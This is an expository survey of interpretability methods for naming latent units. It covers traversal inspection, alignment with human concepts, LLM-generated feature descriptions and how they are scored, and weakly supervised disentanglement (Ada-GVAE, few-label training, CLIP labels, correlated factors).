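Someone with a list of expected factors will also try those words first and may stop at the first one that seems to fit. The layout of a traversal can affect people's judgments too. In the low-medium-high task, people struggled with the true factor for horizontal position when the row of pictures ran in the same direction as the movement, yet they judged vertical position almost perfectly. One safeguard is to show new traversals to a second person who has not seen the name and ask what changes. Another is to write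 down the name and its predicted effect before looking at the test images.

### When a unit matches a person's concept

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) addresses what a correct name would require by treating the person as a second observer of the same data. The model converts an image into latent units, and the person describes the image with their own concepts, which may differ from the factors that produced it. For example, a complicated biological process makes an apple ripen, but most people judge how ripe it is by its redness.

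In their account, naming works like a game with knobs. The person has one knob for each concept and a display of the model's units. If turning the size knob moves one unit in a way the person can follow, the name "size" can transfer to that unit. Marconato and colleagues say that a code is *aligned* with the person's concepts if it meets two conditions:

1. Each named unit responds to only one concept. While that concept stays fixed, the unit stays fixed too, whatever else changes.
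2. As the concept increases, the unit always rises or always falls, on average over any noise.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, under a definition based on deliberately changing one factor at a time. Disentanglement alone is therefore not enough to give a unit a usable name. Suppose a unit encodes the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, as 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. It depends only on size and would get a perfect mutual information gap score for that factor. But someone who steadily increased the unit's value would see the shape jump between sizes and could not predict the next one.

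The conditions allow several units to share a concept, as when one unit records temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Marconato and colleagues extend the conditions to groups of units, such as a distance and an angle that together give an object's position. The person must be able to anticipate how the whole group changes. No formula determines what people can anticipate, so testing this requires user studies. The sine and cosine units can qualify as a group only for someone who can follow how they change together.

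Concepts can also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so raising the temperature should change both the temperature unit and the colour unit, even in a disentangled code. The test for entanglement is to change the colour while keeping the temperature fixed, which should change only the colour unit if the code is disentangled.

Naming units takes far fewer examples when the code is aligned with the concepts. Changing each concept once is then enough to find its unit, so ten yes-or-no concepts need about ten examples. If the code scrambles the concepts, matching it to them may require an example of every combination, up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

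Perfect alignment is rarely necessary. People communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently, and only the concepts they use need to match. But a unit that is well named for one person may be badly named for another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which is essential to some doctors and meaningless to most patients. Labels from a public dataset reflect the concepts of whoever wrote them. They consider it an open problem to collect enough labels from the person who will use the model.

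### Factors that nobody had listed

The best reason to name units after training is that the model can then learn factors nobody listed in advance. β-VAE, for example, learned a unit for image saturation on CelebA. None of CelebA's 40 labels covers saturation, because the people who chose them were describing faces, and saturation is a property of the photograph. Training a model only to predict those labels would not have encouraged a unit for saturation.

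This advantage matters most where labels are scarce and the important factors are unknown. Ross and colleagues mention science and medicine, where researchers hope to learn something from the units themselves. The effort depends on the number of units in the code, not the size of the dataset. Ten units and 20 starting images give 200 traversals to inspect, whether the model learned from ten thousand images or ten million. Ross and colleagues doubt that people could understand a code with a hundred units unless only a few units mattered at a time.

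Labels and inspection work well together. A researcher can use a small labelled set to match units to the known factors, then inspect the remaining active units. If a model has seven active units and five match labelled factors, the other two may duplicate those factors, mix several factors or capture something new. A new factor is often easy to measure once someone has noticed it. For instance, a researcher can calculate saturation directly from the pixels and check the unit against every photograph in the collection without more labels.

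## Having a language model propose the names, and testing them

A person can name ten latent units by hand, but a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's internal activity can have tens of thousands of units or more, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers therefore have another language model write the descriptions. The full procedure is much the same for images and text:

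1. Collect evidence about a unit, such as a traversal or a set of texts that activate it.
2. Give this evidence to a model and ask for a short description.
3. Score the description on evidence that the model has not seen.
4. If the score is low, record that the unit has no clear meaning.

Not every project completes all four steps. The SliderSpace researchers, for example, stopped after the second.

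### Describing a traversal: LatentExplainer

In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE on each of MNIST, dSprites and 3D Shapes, with six latent units per model. For each unit, they made a traversal of 11 images by varying the unit's value from −3 to 3, then asked GPT-4-vision several times what was changing. If the answers were similar enough, they kept the one most like the others; otherwise, they recorded "no clear explanation".

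Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, added information about the model's structure to the question. In a disentangled code, for instance, the effect of one unit should not depend on the value of another:

$$p(z_i \mid z_{i'}=\alpha) = p(z_i \mid z_{i'}=\beta), \qquad i\neq i',\ \alpha\neq\beta .$$

A language model turns this formula into a prompt, using examples that pair symbols with phrases. The equals sign becomes "same", and $p(z_i\mid\cdot)$ becomes "pattern of change". Given the finished prompt, GPT-4o has to name the pattern of change that two rows of images share despite other variations. In both rows, the same unit moves from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, but another unit has a different value in each row. A change that appears in only one row is therefore probably not part of the moving unit's meaning. Other formulas cover codes with grouped units and codes with units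 tied to a known property.

GPT-4o answers the question $n$ times. The certainty score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j).$$

Suppose there are three answers. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.7 to the third, and the second and third have a similarity of 0.3. The certainty is 0.6, and the method returns the first answer because it is closest to the others on average. If the certainty is below 0.2617, the method returns "no clear explanation". Zhu, Choi and colleagues chose this threshold to match the judgements of three annotators, counting a unit as clear if at least two saw a pattern.

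The paper tests LatentExplainer on VAEs trained on 3D Shapes, dSprites and CelebA-HQ (30,000 high-quality photographs of celebrities), and on diffusion models of faces, animals and churches. The baselines were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the added prompt or the certainty step. Adding LatentExplainer improved nearly all the scores. The table gives GPT-4o's results for β-TCVAE on ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the wording overlaps with the annotators' descriptions.

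| Version | 3D Shapes | dSprites | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 29.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| LatentExplainer without the structural prompt | 31.7 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| LatentExplainer without the certainty step | 37.4 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| Complete LatentExplainer | 49.1 | 37.3 | 55.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the structural prompt. Without it, GPT-4o often gave no explanation or described something that happened in only one row. However, the prompt assumes the unit has a consistent effect. This is false if the code is entangled, and the prompt may then lead GPT-4o to describe a pattern anyway.

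The scores are also a weak test of whether the names are right. The annotators saw the same images and prompts as the models, so the descriptions were not tested on new images. Descriptions with opposite meanings can also have similar wording. For example, "the shape gets larger from left to right" and "the shape gets smaller from left to right" share seven of their eight words.

### When every answer repeats the same mistake

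In the 2024 study by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, one of the 3D Shapes units changed the orientation of the wall. GPT-4-vision described it as changing the background colour, and this description passed the certainty threshold. If ten answers are all "the background colour changes from light to dark", their average similarity is 1 whether or not the description is correct. Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

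Such errors were common. GPT-4-vision tended to report changes in colour and miss changes in size, position and orientation. Zhu, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4o still had trouble with position and orientation, which account for three of the five factors in dSprites. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but agreement would be no better at detecting the ones they still make consistently.

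The certainty score is meant to detect whether there is a pattern at all, and the evidence that it does even this is thin. In the 2024 study, a randomly chosen clear row had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unclear one. But the study had only 54 rows (six units from each of nine models), and the published precision and recall imply that just five were unclear. Accepting every row would have given an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95, compared with 0.97 using the threshold. Each new set-up also needs its own threshold. The 2024 study used 0.7434 and LatentExplainer used 0.2617. Of the 15 accepted explanations that the LatentExplainer paper shows with their certainty scores, only one would have passed the higher threshold.

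Asking several models helps if they make different mistakes. *DECODE* (2026) collects descriptions of each unit from three models and calculates how far they agree, along with three scores for each description. But three models given the same unrepresentative examples can agree on a wrong name. Encoding images that differ only in wall colour tests the wall unit directly. If the unit represents colour, its value should change.

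### Predicting when a text unit is active

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each neuron's *activation* at a token is a number that measures how strongly the neuron responds there. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2, an older language model, based on texts that activated it. They tested each description by *simulation*, in which a model reads the description and a text, then predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

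Even a high score did not mean that a description was accurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences that matched each description and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the sentences that matched its description, and the description covered 50% of the text that activated it. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate.

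Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\% .$$

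The other 95% of the time, nothing in the test could expose the error. Testing the description on both years would show that it is wrong half the time.

Simulation also takes a lot of computation, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned the test into a series of yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and judges whether each text activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens activate the unit. Across 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

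The two tests catch different errors. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It identifies the right token in every activating text, so it can do well on fuzzing, but in detection it wrongly matches other texts that contain "stop". The description "stop after don't" is too narrow and misses the texts with "won't".

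Detection scores can be misleading because the tests usually contain equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, while real activations are rare. Suppose a description matches 90% of activating texts and 10% of the rest. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 90%. If the unit is active in one text in 10,000, a million texts contain 100 activating ones. The description would match 90 of these, along with about 100,000 texts that do not activate the unit. A balanced test built from random texts is also unlikely to include near misses, such as "stop" in other contexts.

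### Good scores from untrained networks

If a high score means that a unit represents something the language model has learned, units from an untrained model should score badly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of language models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, then had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 units from each autoencoder. The fuzzing scores for the normal and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models.

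As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the vector that represents each input token with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to about chance level. The test can therefore detect units with no consistent relation to the text, but a unit can have such a relation even if the network has learned nothing. In an ordinary untrained network, the word "papers" is always represented by the same input vector, and the random weights can preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a "papers" unit. They found such a unit, and its description was largely correct.

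The trained and untrained models did differ in how widely a unit's activation was spread over tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread by entropy, which is 0 bits for a unit that responds to one token and 3 bits for a unit that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some units responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. In the untrained models, units with good scores mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average description score cannot show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they do not conclude that the autoencoders learn nothing from them.

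Making parts of the autoencoder itself random also does surprisingly little harm. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the direction that each unit adds to the language model's activity within about 37° of a random starting direction. Detection scores averaged 0.87, against 0.90 without this limit, but a 37° limit still leaves room for learning. A stricter version chose at random how the units read the activity and kept that fixed, and only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7.

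The outcome of such controls depends on how researchers look for units. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw activations of three language models without an autoencoder. When the models' weights were random, none of 175 candidates reached the required score in two models, and 11 did in the third. An unsupervised search of the random models found only one unit in 600 attempts, and the tokens it responded to had nothing in common.

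Part of a score can also come from how the test was built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 units on Neuronpedia, a public library of such descriptions. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979 without using the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text collection, the sample of examples and the model writing the descriptions affected scores more than the autoencoder did. A score is therefore most useful when compared with the same test's scores for a randomly assigned description and for a unit from a random network.

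### Changing the unit and reading the output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a name predicts when a unit is active. A name such as "reputation" also implies how changing the unit should affect the model's output. Testing this is like making new traversals in an image model. Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the described neurons had such effects. But a model may spread a year over many neurons, so this result is evidence against using single neurons as well as against the descriptions.

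Paulo and colleagues turned the idea into a score. They generate text with and without a change to the unit, and measure how much more probable the description $d$ becomes to a language model that reads the changed text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(d \mid \text{changed text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(d \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

If the probability always rises from 0.001 to 0.01, $S$ is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. A large enough change can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe but shows little about its normal behaviour. Units are therefore compared at equal strength, measured as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change.

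Units from a trained autoencoder scored higher than units from a random one, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. The test also found meanings that the other scores missed. For example, one unit of Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation. On average, units with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore bases descriptions partly on the tokens that a unit makes more likely, and tests them against both inputs and outputs. Its output test was fairly noisy, and the method can only describe effects that the model's vocabulary can express.

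Guo, Li and Chen (2026) confirm in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the texts that activate a unit are a poor guide to its effect. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the unit most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the unit ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but across four pairs of language model and autoencoder, predictions based on association also got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the unit, were right in 91–97%. Gradients need only one extra pass through the model per prompt, so researchers can use them to choose which units to test properly.

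In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for units that represented given concepts. Several agents found units that almost perfectly separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but very few of these units could reliably steer the model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that describe a model's internal state in words and test the description by whether another network can rebuild the state from it. Several incompatible descriptions can pass this test, and changing the state would show which of them correctly predicts the model's behaviour.

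An intervention test still has to target the unit being named. Korznikov and colleagues also measured whether people can edit facts through an autoencoder, for example by changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French. Autoencoders limited to near-random directions scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72, but those with completely fixed directions scored about 0.6. This test uses labelled examples to select a set of units to change together. Success shows that the set contains the necessary information, but does not support a name for any single unit in it.

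### What automation saves, and what it leaves to people

Using a language model mainly saves labour. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, at 2024 prices, describing a million units with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. Scoring the descriptions by detection would cost about $5,900, or about 30 times as much, and scoring them by simulating each token separately would cost about $187,000. The descriptions scored about as well as ones written by a person.

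A name proposed by a language model can still cover only part of a unit's effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that when a unit mixed several factors, the model's name usually covered just one of them, as a person might call the unit that blends age and sex "age". Mixed units tended to get lower certainty scores, which gives some warning.

The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of starting images in a manual traversal. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a unit's strongest activations were precise but missed many weaker activations, while descriptions based on examples from the whole range could be too vague to be useful. Their excerpts were 32 tokens long, so a unit that depends on text a page earlier would probably get a poor description.

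Describing units one at a time also fails for units that only make sense together, such as a pair that encodes the sine and cosine of an angle. LatentExplainer can use information about which units belong together, but only if someone supplies it.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some units may represent concepts that people have no word for. The answer "no clear meaning" could apply to such a unit or to one that does nothing, so before discarding a unit, a researcher should check whether changing it alters the output.

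## Weak supervision in images: what it fixes and what it costs

All the naming methods so far start from a code that has already been learned. Weak supervision instead supplies some information about the factors during training, which can settle two separate questions: whether unit 3 responds to size alone or to a blend of size and brightness (the axes), and whether anyone knows that unit 3 represents size (the names).

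A label such as "size 4 of 6", or a judgement that one object is larger than another, can help both to fix the axes and to name the units, because the designer can tie it to a chosen unit. Pairs of neighbouring video frames are easier to collect. The two frames probably share most of their factors, but nobody has recorded which ones, so these pairs can fix the axes without naming any of the units.

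### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what each kind of information guarantees. They split disentanglement into two properties, here applied to a unit that is meant to represent size:

- The unit is *consistent* with size if the size stays the same whenever the unit does, whatever happens to the other units.
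- The unit is *restricted* to size if changing it alone changes nothing except size.

A unit can have one property without the other. Suppose a generator has three units and draws shapes with

$$\text{size} = z_1,\qquad \text{brightness} = z_2\cos z_1 - z_3\sin z_1,\qquad \text{position} = z_2\sin z_1 + z_3\cos z_1 .$$

Fixing $z_1$ fixes the size, so $z_1$ is consistent with size. But if $z_2 = 1$ and $z_3 = 0$, raising $z_1$ from 0 to 1.57 lowers the brightness from 1 to 0 and moves the position from 0 to 1, so $z_1$ is not restricted to size. Someone who used $z_1$ as a size slider would also move and dim the shape.

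Changing the other two units never affects size, so as a pair they are restricted to brightness and position, but fixing them does not fix either factor. In general, a group of units is consistent with its factors exactly when the remaining units are restricted to theirs. Shu and colleagues also proved that if either property holds for two groups of units, it holds for their union and their overlap.

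If every unit is consistent with its own factor, the whole code is disentangled. When $z_1$ changes alone, the other units stay fixed and keep their factors fixed, so only size can change.

### What labels, matched pairs and rankings guarantee

Shu and colleagues considered three kinds of weak supervision. *Restricted labelling* gives the values of some factors but not others. *Match pairing* gives pairs of images that share a known factor. For example, it is easier to collect photographs of two people wearing the same glasses than to label the style of the glasses. *Rank pairing* records which of two images has more of some property.

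A GAN can use this information in training. For pairs that share size, for instance, the generator draws one value for $z_1$ and two separate sets of values for the other units, and makes two images. The discriminator compares these pairs with real pairs that share size. If the two kinds of pair have exactly the same distribution, any two generated images with the same $z_1$ must have the same size. Labels and rankings work similarly, and all three guarantee that $z_1$ is consistent with size.

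Size labels, size-matched pairs and size rankings do not guarantee that $z_1$ is restricted to size. If brightness and position are independent standard normals in the data, the three-unit generator above fits all three perfectly, because rotating $z_2$ and $z_3$ leaves their distribution unchanged. Ruling out that generator requires either supervision on the other factors as well or pairs that differ only in size. Because these pairs share every other factor, they guarantee restrictiveness by the rule about remaining units.

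In all these cases the designer assigns the name "size" to a unit before training starts. Matched pairs don't fix the unit's direction, because images with equal values of $z_1$ also have equal values of $-z_1$. A ranking fixes the direction, and a numerical label fixes both the direction and the scale.

The guarantees held well in experiments on 3D Shapes. When Shu and colleagues labelled one factor at a time, the matching unit scored at least 0.99 for consistency (1 is perfect), and no unlabelled factor scored above 0.37. With rankings, the supervised factors scored 0.96 to 0.99. With pairs or rankings for every factor, the mutual information gap was consistently high on all five datasets. The proofs assume that every factor can be recovered from the image and that the generator matches the data exactly, which a real GAN achieves only approximately.

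In 864 models, each trained to have only one of the two properties for a single factor, the properties were still strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.56 to 0.85 depending on the factor. The supervision did not require this correlation, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias. They suspect it has misled researchers into thinking that labels for one factor are enough to separate it. In one existing model they examined, however, a unit was consistent with object colour but also changed the object's shape.

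### Ada-GVAE: pairs that share unknown factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, introduced a method that needs less supervision. It trains on pairs of images that differ in some factors and share the rest, with no record of which factors changed or how many. Their motivating example is video of a robot arm, where some joints move between two frames and others stay still.

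They first proved that such pairs can make the factors identifiable, which single images cannot do without further assumptions. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, and that a smooth, invertible process turns them into images. It also assumes that the number of changed factors is known and constant, and that the sets of shared factors in two randomly chosen pairs sometimes overlap in exactly one factor. For example, if there are three factors and one changes in each pair, one pair might share size and colour while another shares size and angle. Size is the only factor that both pairs share, so comparing them isolates it.

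Taken literally, the last condition fails when there are five factors and only one changes in each pair, because at least three factors then stay the same in any two pairs. The argument still works in this case, since each pair isolates the factor that changed. But a code could mix two factors that always change together or not at all, because nothing in the pairs would separate them.

The practical method, Ada-GVAE, is a small change to β-VAE. The encoder processes both images, and for each unit $i$ the training program calculates the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two resulting distributions. If the noise in both is $\sigma$, this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. The program then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest:

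$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i\big).$$

Suppose five units have KL divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 4.0, 0.1 and 0.3. The threshold is $(4.0+0.1)/2 = 2.05$, so only the third unit counts as changed. For each of the other four, the program averages the means and variances from the two images and uses the result for both. The decoder must then rebuild both images from codes that differ only in the third unit. If the images differ in size and unit 1 held a little of the information about size, averaging removes that difference from unit 1. The reconstructions improve only if unit 3 carries all the information about size.

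Once the encoder is disentangled, the threshold finds the right number of changed factors if only one factor changes or if the changes are of similar strength. Locatello and colleagues write that it always does, but it can miss a weaker change. Suppose two factors change and the KL divergences are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 2. The threshold is 5, so the program averages away the fifth unit's change although it was real. This may be one reason the method worked less well as more factors changed per pair.

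### How much the pairs helped

The study compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets. The table shows median DCI disentanglement scores when the number of changed factors in each pair is random.

| Dataset | β-VAE | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Rendered cars | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
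| Photographs of toys | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Photographs of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The gains were large on three datasets but almost zero on the images of toys. They also depended on which score was used. For example, on the robot arm images, Ada-GVAE's median mutual information gap was 0.284, about the same as FactorVAE's 0.286.

The best weight on the KL penalty was usually β = 1, so training on pairs separated the factors without the loss of detail that a high β causes. The reconstruction error on pairs was a usable guide to which runs had separated the factors, whereas no label-free training quantity had worked reliably for models trained on single images. Models with a low error on pairs also tended to do better on later tasks, including one in which a factor had one value in all of a classifier's training images and only other values in the test images.

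More information about the pairs helps only if it is complete. GVAE, an older method, receives a list of which factors changed. It generally did better than Ada-GVAE when exactly one factor had changed and the list included it. When several had changed but the list included only one, GVAE scored well below Ada-GVAE because it forced units to agree on factors that differed.

A program generated all these pairs by resampling some of the true factors. Real video is less controlled, and Locatello and colleagues left datasets with unobserved factors to later work. SlowVAE also has an identifiability proof, yet it relied on convenient structure in the test images. Ada-GVAE may do the same, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the theorem.

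Even if Ada-GVAE separates the factors perfectly, its units have no names, so a person still has to inspect traversals or match the units to factors with a small labelled set. The matching should be easier than for β-VAE, because the methods that Fokkema and colleagues tested assume one unit per concept, and training on pairs makes that assumption more plausible.

### Training with a hundred labels

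Someone who plans to label a hundred images anyway could do it before training. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to use such labels, across more than 52,000 models and four datasets. The first is to train many models without labels and keep the one that scores best on the labelled images. The second is to include the labels in the training objective.

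Selection alone worked fairly well. With only 100 labelled images, the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement ranked models in much the same order as most scores calculated from 10,000. SAP was less reliable because 100 labels are too few to train its classifiers on a factor such as the type of car, which has 183 values.

To train with labels, Locatello and colleagues rescaled each factor to run from 0 to 1 and assigned it to one unit. If $v_i$ is the rescaled label and $\mu_i$ the unit's mean, the extra loss for a labelled image is

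$$-\sum_i \Big[v_i \ln s(\mu_i) + (1-v_i)\ln\big(1-s(\mu_i)\big)\Big], \qquad s(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}} .$$

In dSprites, a shape in the third of the six sizes has a size label of 0.4, and the loss on that label is lowest when the size unit's mean is $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$. Unlabelled images contribute only the usual VAE objective, but they help, since an encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse.

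The next table shows how often training with 100 labelled images beat using them only for selection, over random choices of dataset and score.

| Labels | Training beat selection |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Each label has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two of the factors labelled | 50.0% |

Careless labels therefore do little harm, but leaving factors unlabelled removes the advantage. With 1,000 images, however, training was ahead again, at 62.6%, even with only two factors labelled. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. Labelling all five factors in 100 dSprites images, about 0.01% of the dataset, takes 500 judgements.

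The loss also treats the order of a factor's values as meaningful. To test this, Locatello and colleagues shuffled the order, so that the labels for small, medium and large might become 2, 3 and 1. With ordered labels, training had beaten models selected by mutual information gap with 100 labels in 54–65% of trials, depending on the type of VAE. With shuffled labels, it beat them in only 31–40%. The separation scores ignore order, so the drop reflects worse training. Ordered labels also help with naming because they push a unit to rise or fall steadily with its factor, which is Marconato and colleagues' second condition for a usable name.

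### Labels from CLIP, and a place for everything else

Few-label training is difficult with photographs because nobody can list every factor of a face. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen, 2021) divides the code in two. One part holds the attributes the user lists, such as age and hair colour. The other, the *residual code*, holds everything else needed to rebuild the image.

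Each listed attribute has its own classifier. The generator receives the image's label for the attribute if there is one, and otherwise the classifier's prediction. A penalty pushes this prediction towards one definite answer. Without it, the exact percentages in a prediction such as 37% blond and 63% red could carry information about some other property of the face. A separate penalty and added noise limit the information in the residual code, so that it doesn't also record the listed attributes.

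On the standard test images, Gabbay and colleagues labelled some factors in a few images and left the rest entirely unlabelled. With 100 labels per listed factor, the few-label β-VAE's DCI disentanglement for those factors was only 0.03 on 3D Shapes and 0.01 on dSprites, while the divided code scored 1.00 and 0.75. Using the unlabelled images also improved the attribute classifiers. On dSprites with 1,000 labels, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 46% for classifiers trained on the labels alone.

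For photographs, the method uses CLIP to generate the labels. The user lists the possible values as phrases, such as "a person with blond hair", and CLIP scores how well each image matches each phrase. The method labels only the few best matches for each value, because CLIP is unreliable on borderline images and because some values overlap, as "glasses" and "shades" do. It can use these incomplete labels because it was designed to handle missing ones. In pictures of animals, it could change the species while keeping the pose, although nobody had labelled pose.

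This replaces thousands of human judgements with a list of phrases, but adding an attribute means training again. The residual code may mix everything missing from the list. Pose, for example, has no unit of its own that a user could adjust. The names also mean whatever CLIP associates with the phrases, and Gabbay and colleagues warn that CLIP's training data contain many biases.

### Teaching a robot with one label per demonstration

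Labels can also come from the person who will use the model. In *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement*, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2021) recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person guided a robot arm to press down on a table near a red cube. Each demonstration had one label from one of five pairs: left or right, front or behind, soft or hard, short or long, and fast or slow. A press labelled "soft" might also have been slow, but the demonstrator did not have to label its speed.

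The model was a VAE with eight latent units, trained on camera images, joint angles and joint forces. Five of the units were each trained to predict the labels of one group, and missing labels were left out of the loss. The unit that predicted "soft" or "hard" was the unit for force, so Hristov and Ramamoorthy did not need a separate naming step. Each group had only two labels, but the units were continuous, so the force unit could represent degrees of softness.

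To test the units, they had each model generate movements to fit a label and checked the results with hand-written rules. Label training raised the VAE's success rate from 4% to 92% for "soft" presses, from 59% to 90% for "long" ones and from 52% to 68% for "fast" ones. The rate for soft presses had been so low because nearly everything the VAE generated without label training was hard. A related model with a different prior produced soft presses 98% of the time without label training, which lowered its success rate for slow ones from 93% to 84%. The clearer benefit was in combining labels, because only the models trained with labels could reliably produce movements such as "hard, long and fast" when three units were set separately.

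The evidence is limited because Hristov and Ramamoorthy chose the thresholds in the rules after studying the demonstrations and did not run the generated movements on the robot. The other three units had no labels and recorded whatever else the model needed to reproduce the movements. Understanding them would still take the usual inspection by hand.

### When the factors are correlated

In most of the experiments above, the factors varied independently, but in real collections they often don't. Tall people tend to have long feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested what this does to the unsupervised methods by correlating one pair of factors at a time. On 3D Shapes, for example, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was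 proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

At the strongest setting, $\sigma = 0.2$, a combination whose values differ by 0.6 is about 1% as likely as one whose values are equal. At $\sigma = 0.7$, it is 69% as likely.

With strong correlation, the models typically mixed the two factors. In the run with the best DCI score, one unit made the object larger while turning the view, along the line where the data lay, and another changed both factors in the direction across that line. The linked pair's average score, where higher means harder to separate, was 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.2$, 0.13 at $\sigma = 0.7$ and 0.08 with no correlation. Other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was weaker on dSprites and the robot arm. Träuble and colleagues also warn that scores averaged over all factors can hide the problem, much as they hid β-VAE's failure on hue.

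This happens because a VAE's prior draws its units independently. A model with one unit for height and another for foot length would therefore generate many tall people with tiny feet, who don't appear in the data. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under such a prior, a model can match the distribution of correlated data exactly only if its code is entangled. Entangled codes therefore fit correlated data better than disentangled ones, which is a worse problem than the one in the impossibility theorem, where the two fit equally well.

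The damage is mostly that the two units each mix size and angle. The same model could accurately rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that it had never seen in training, so the two units together still held the information, and the mixing can be undone after training. Träuble and colleagues took a small set of images with labels for the two linked factors, found the two units that mattered most for predicting them, and used linear regression to estimate the factors from those units. If the units store $u = (c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (c_1-c_2)/\sqrt2$, the regression only has to learn that $c_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $c_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt2$.

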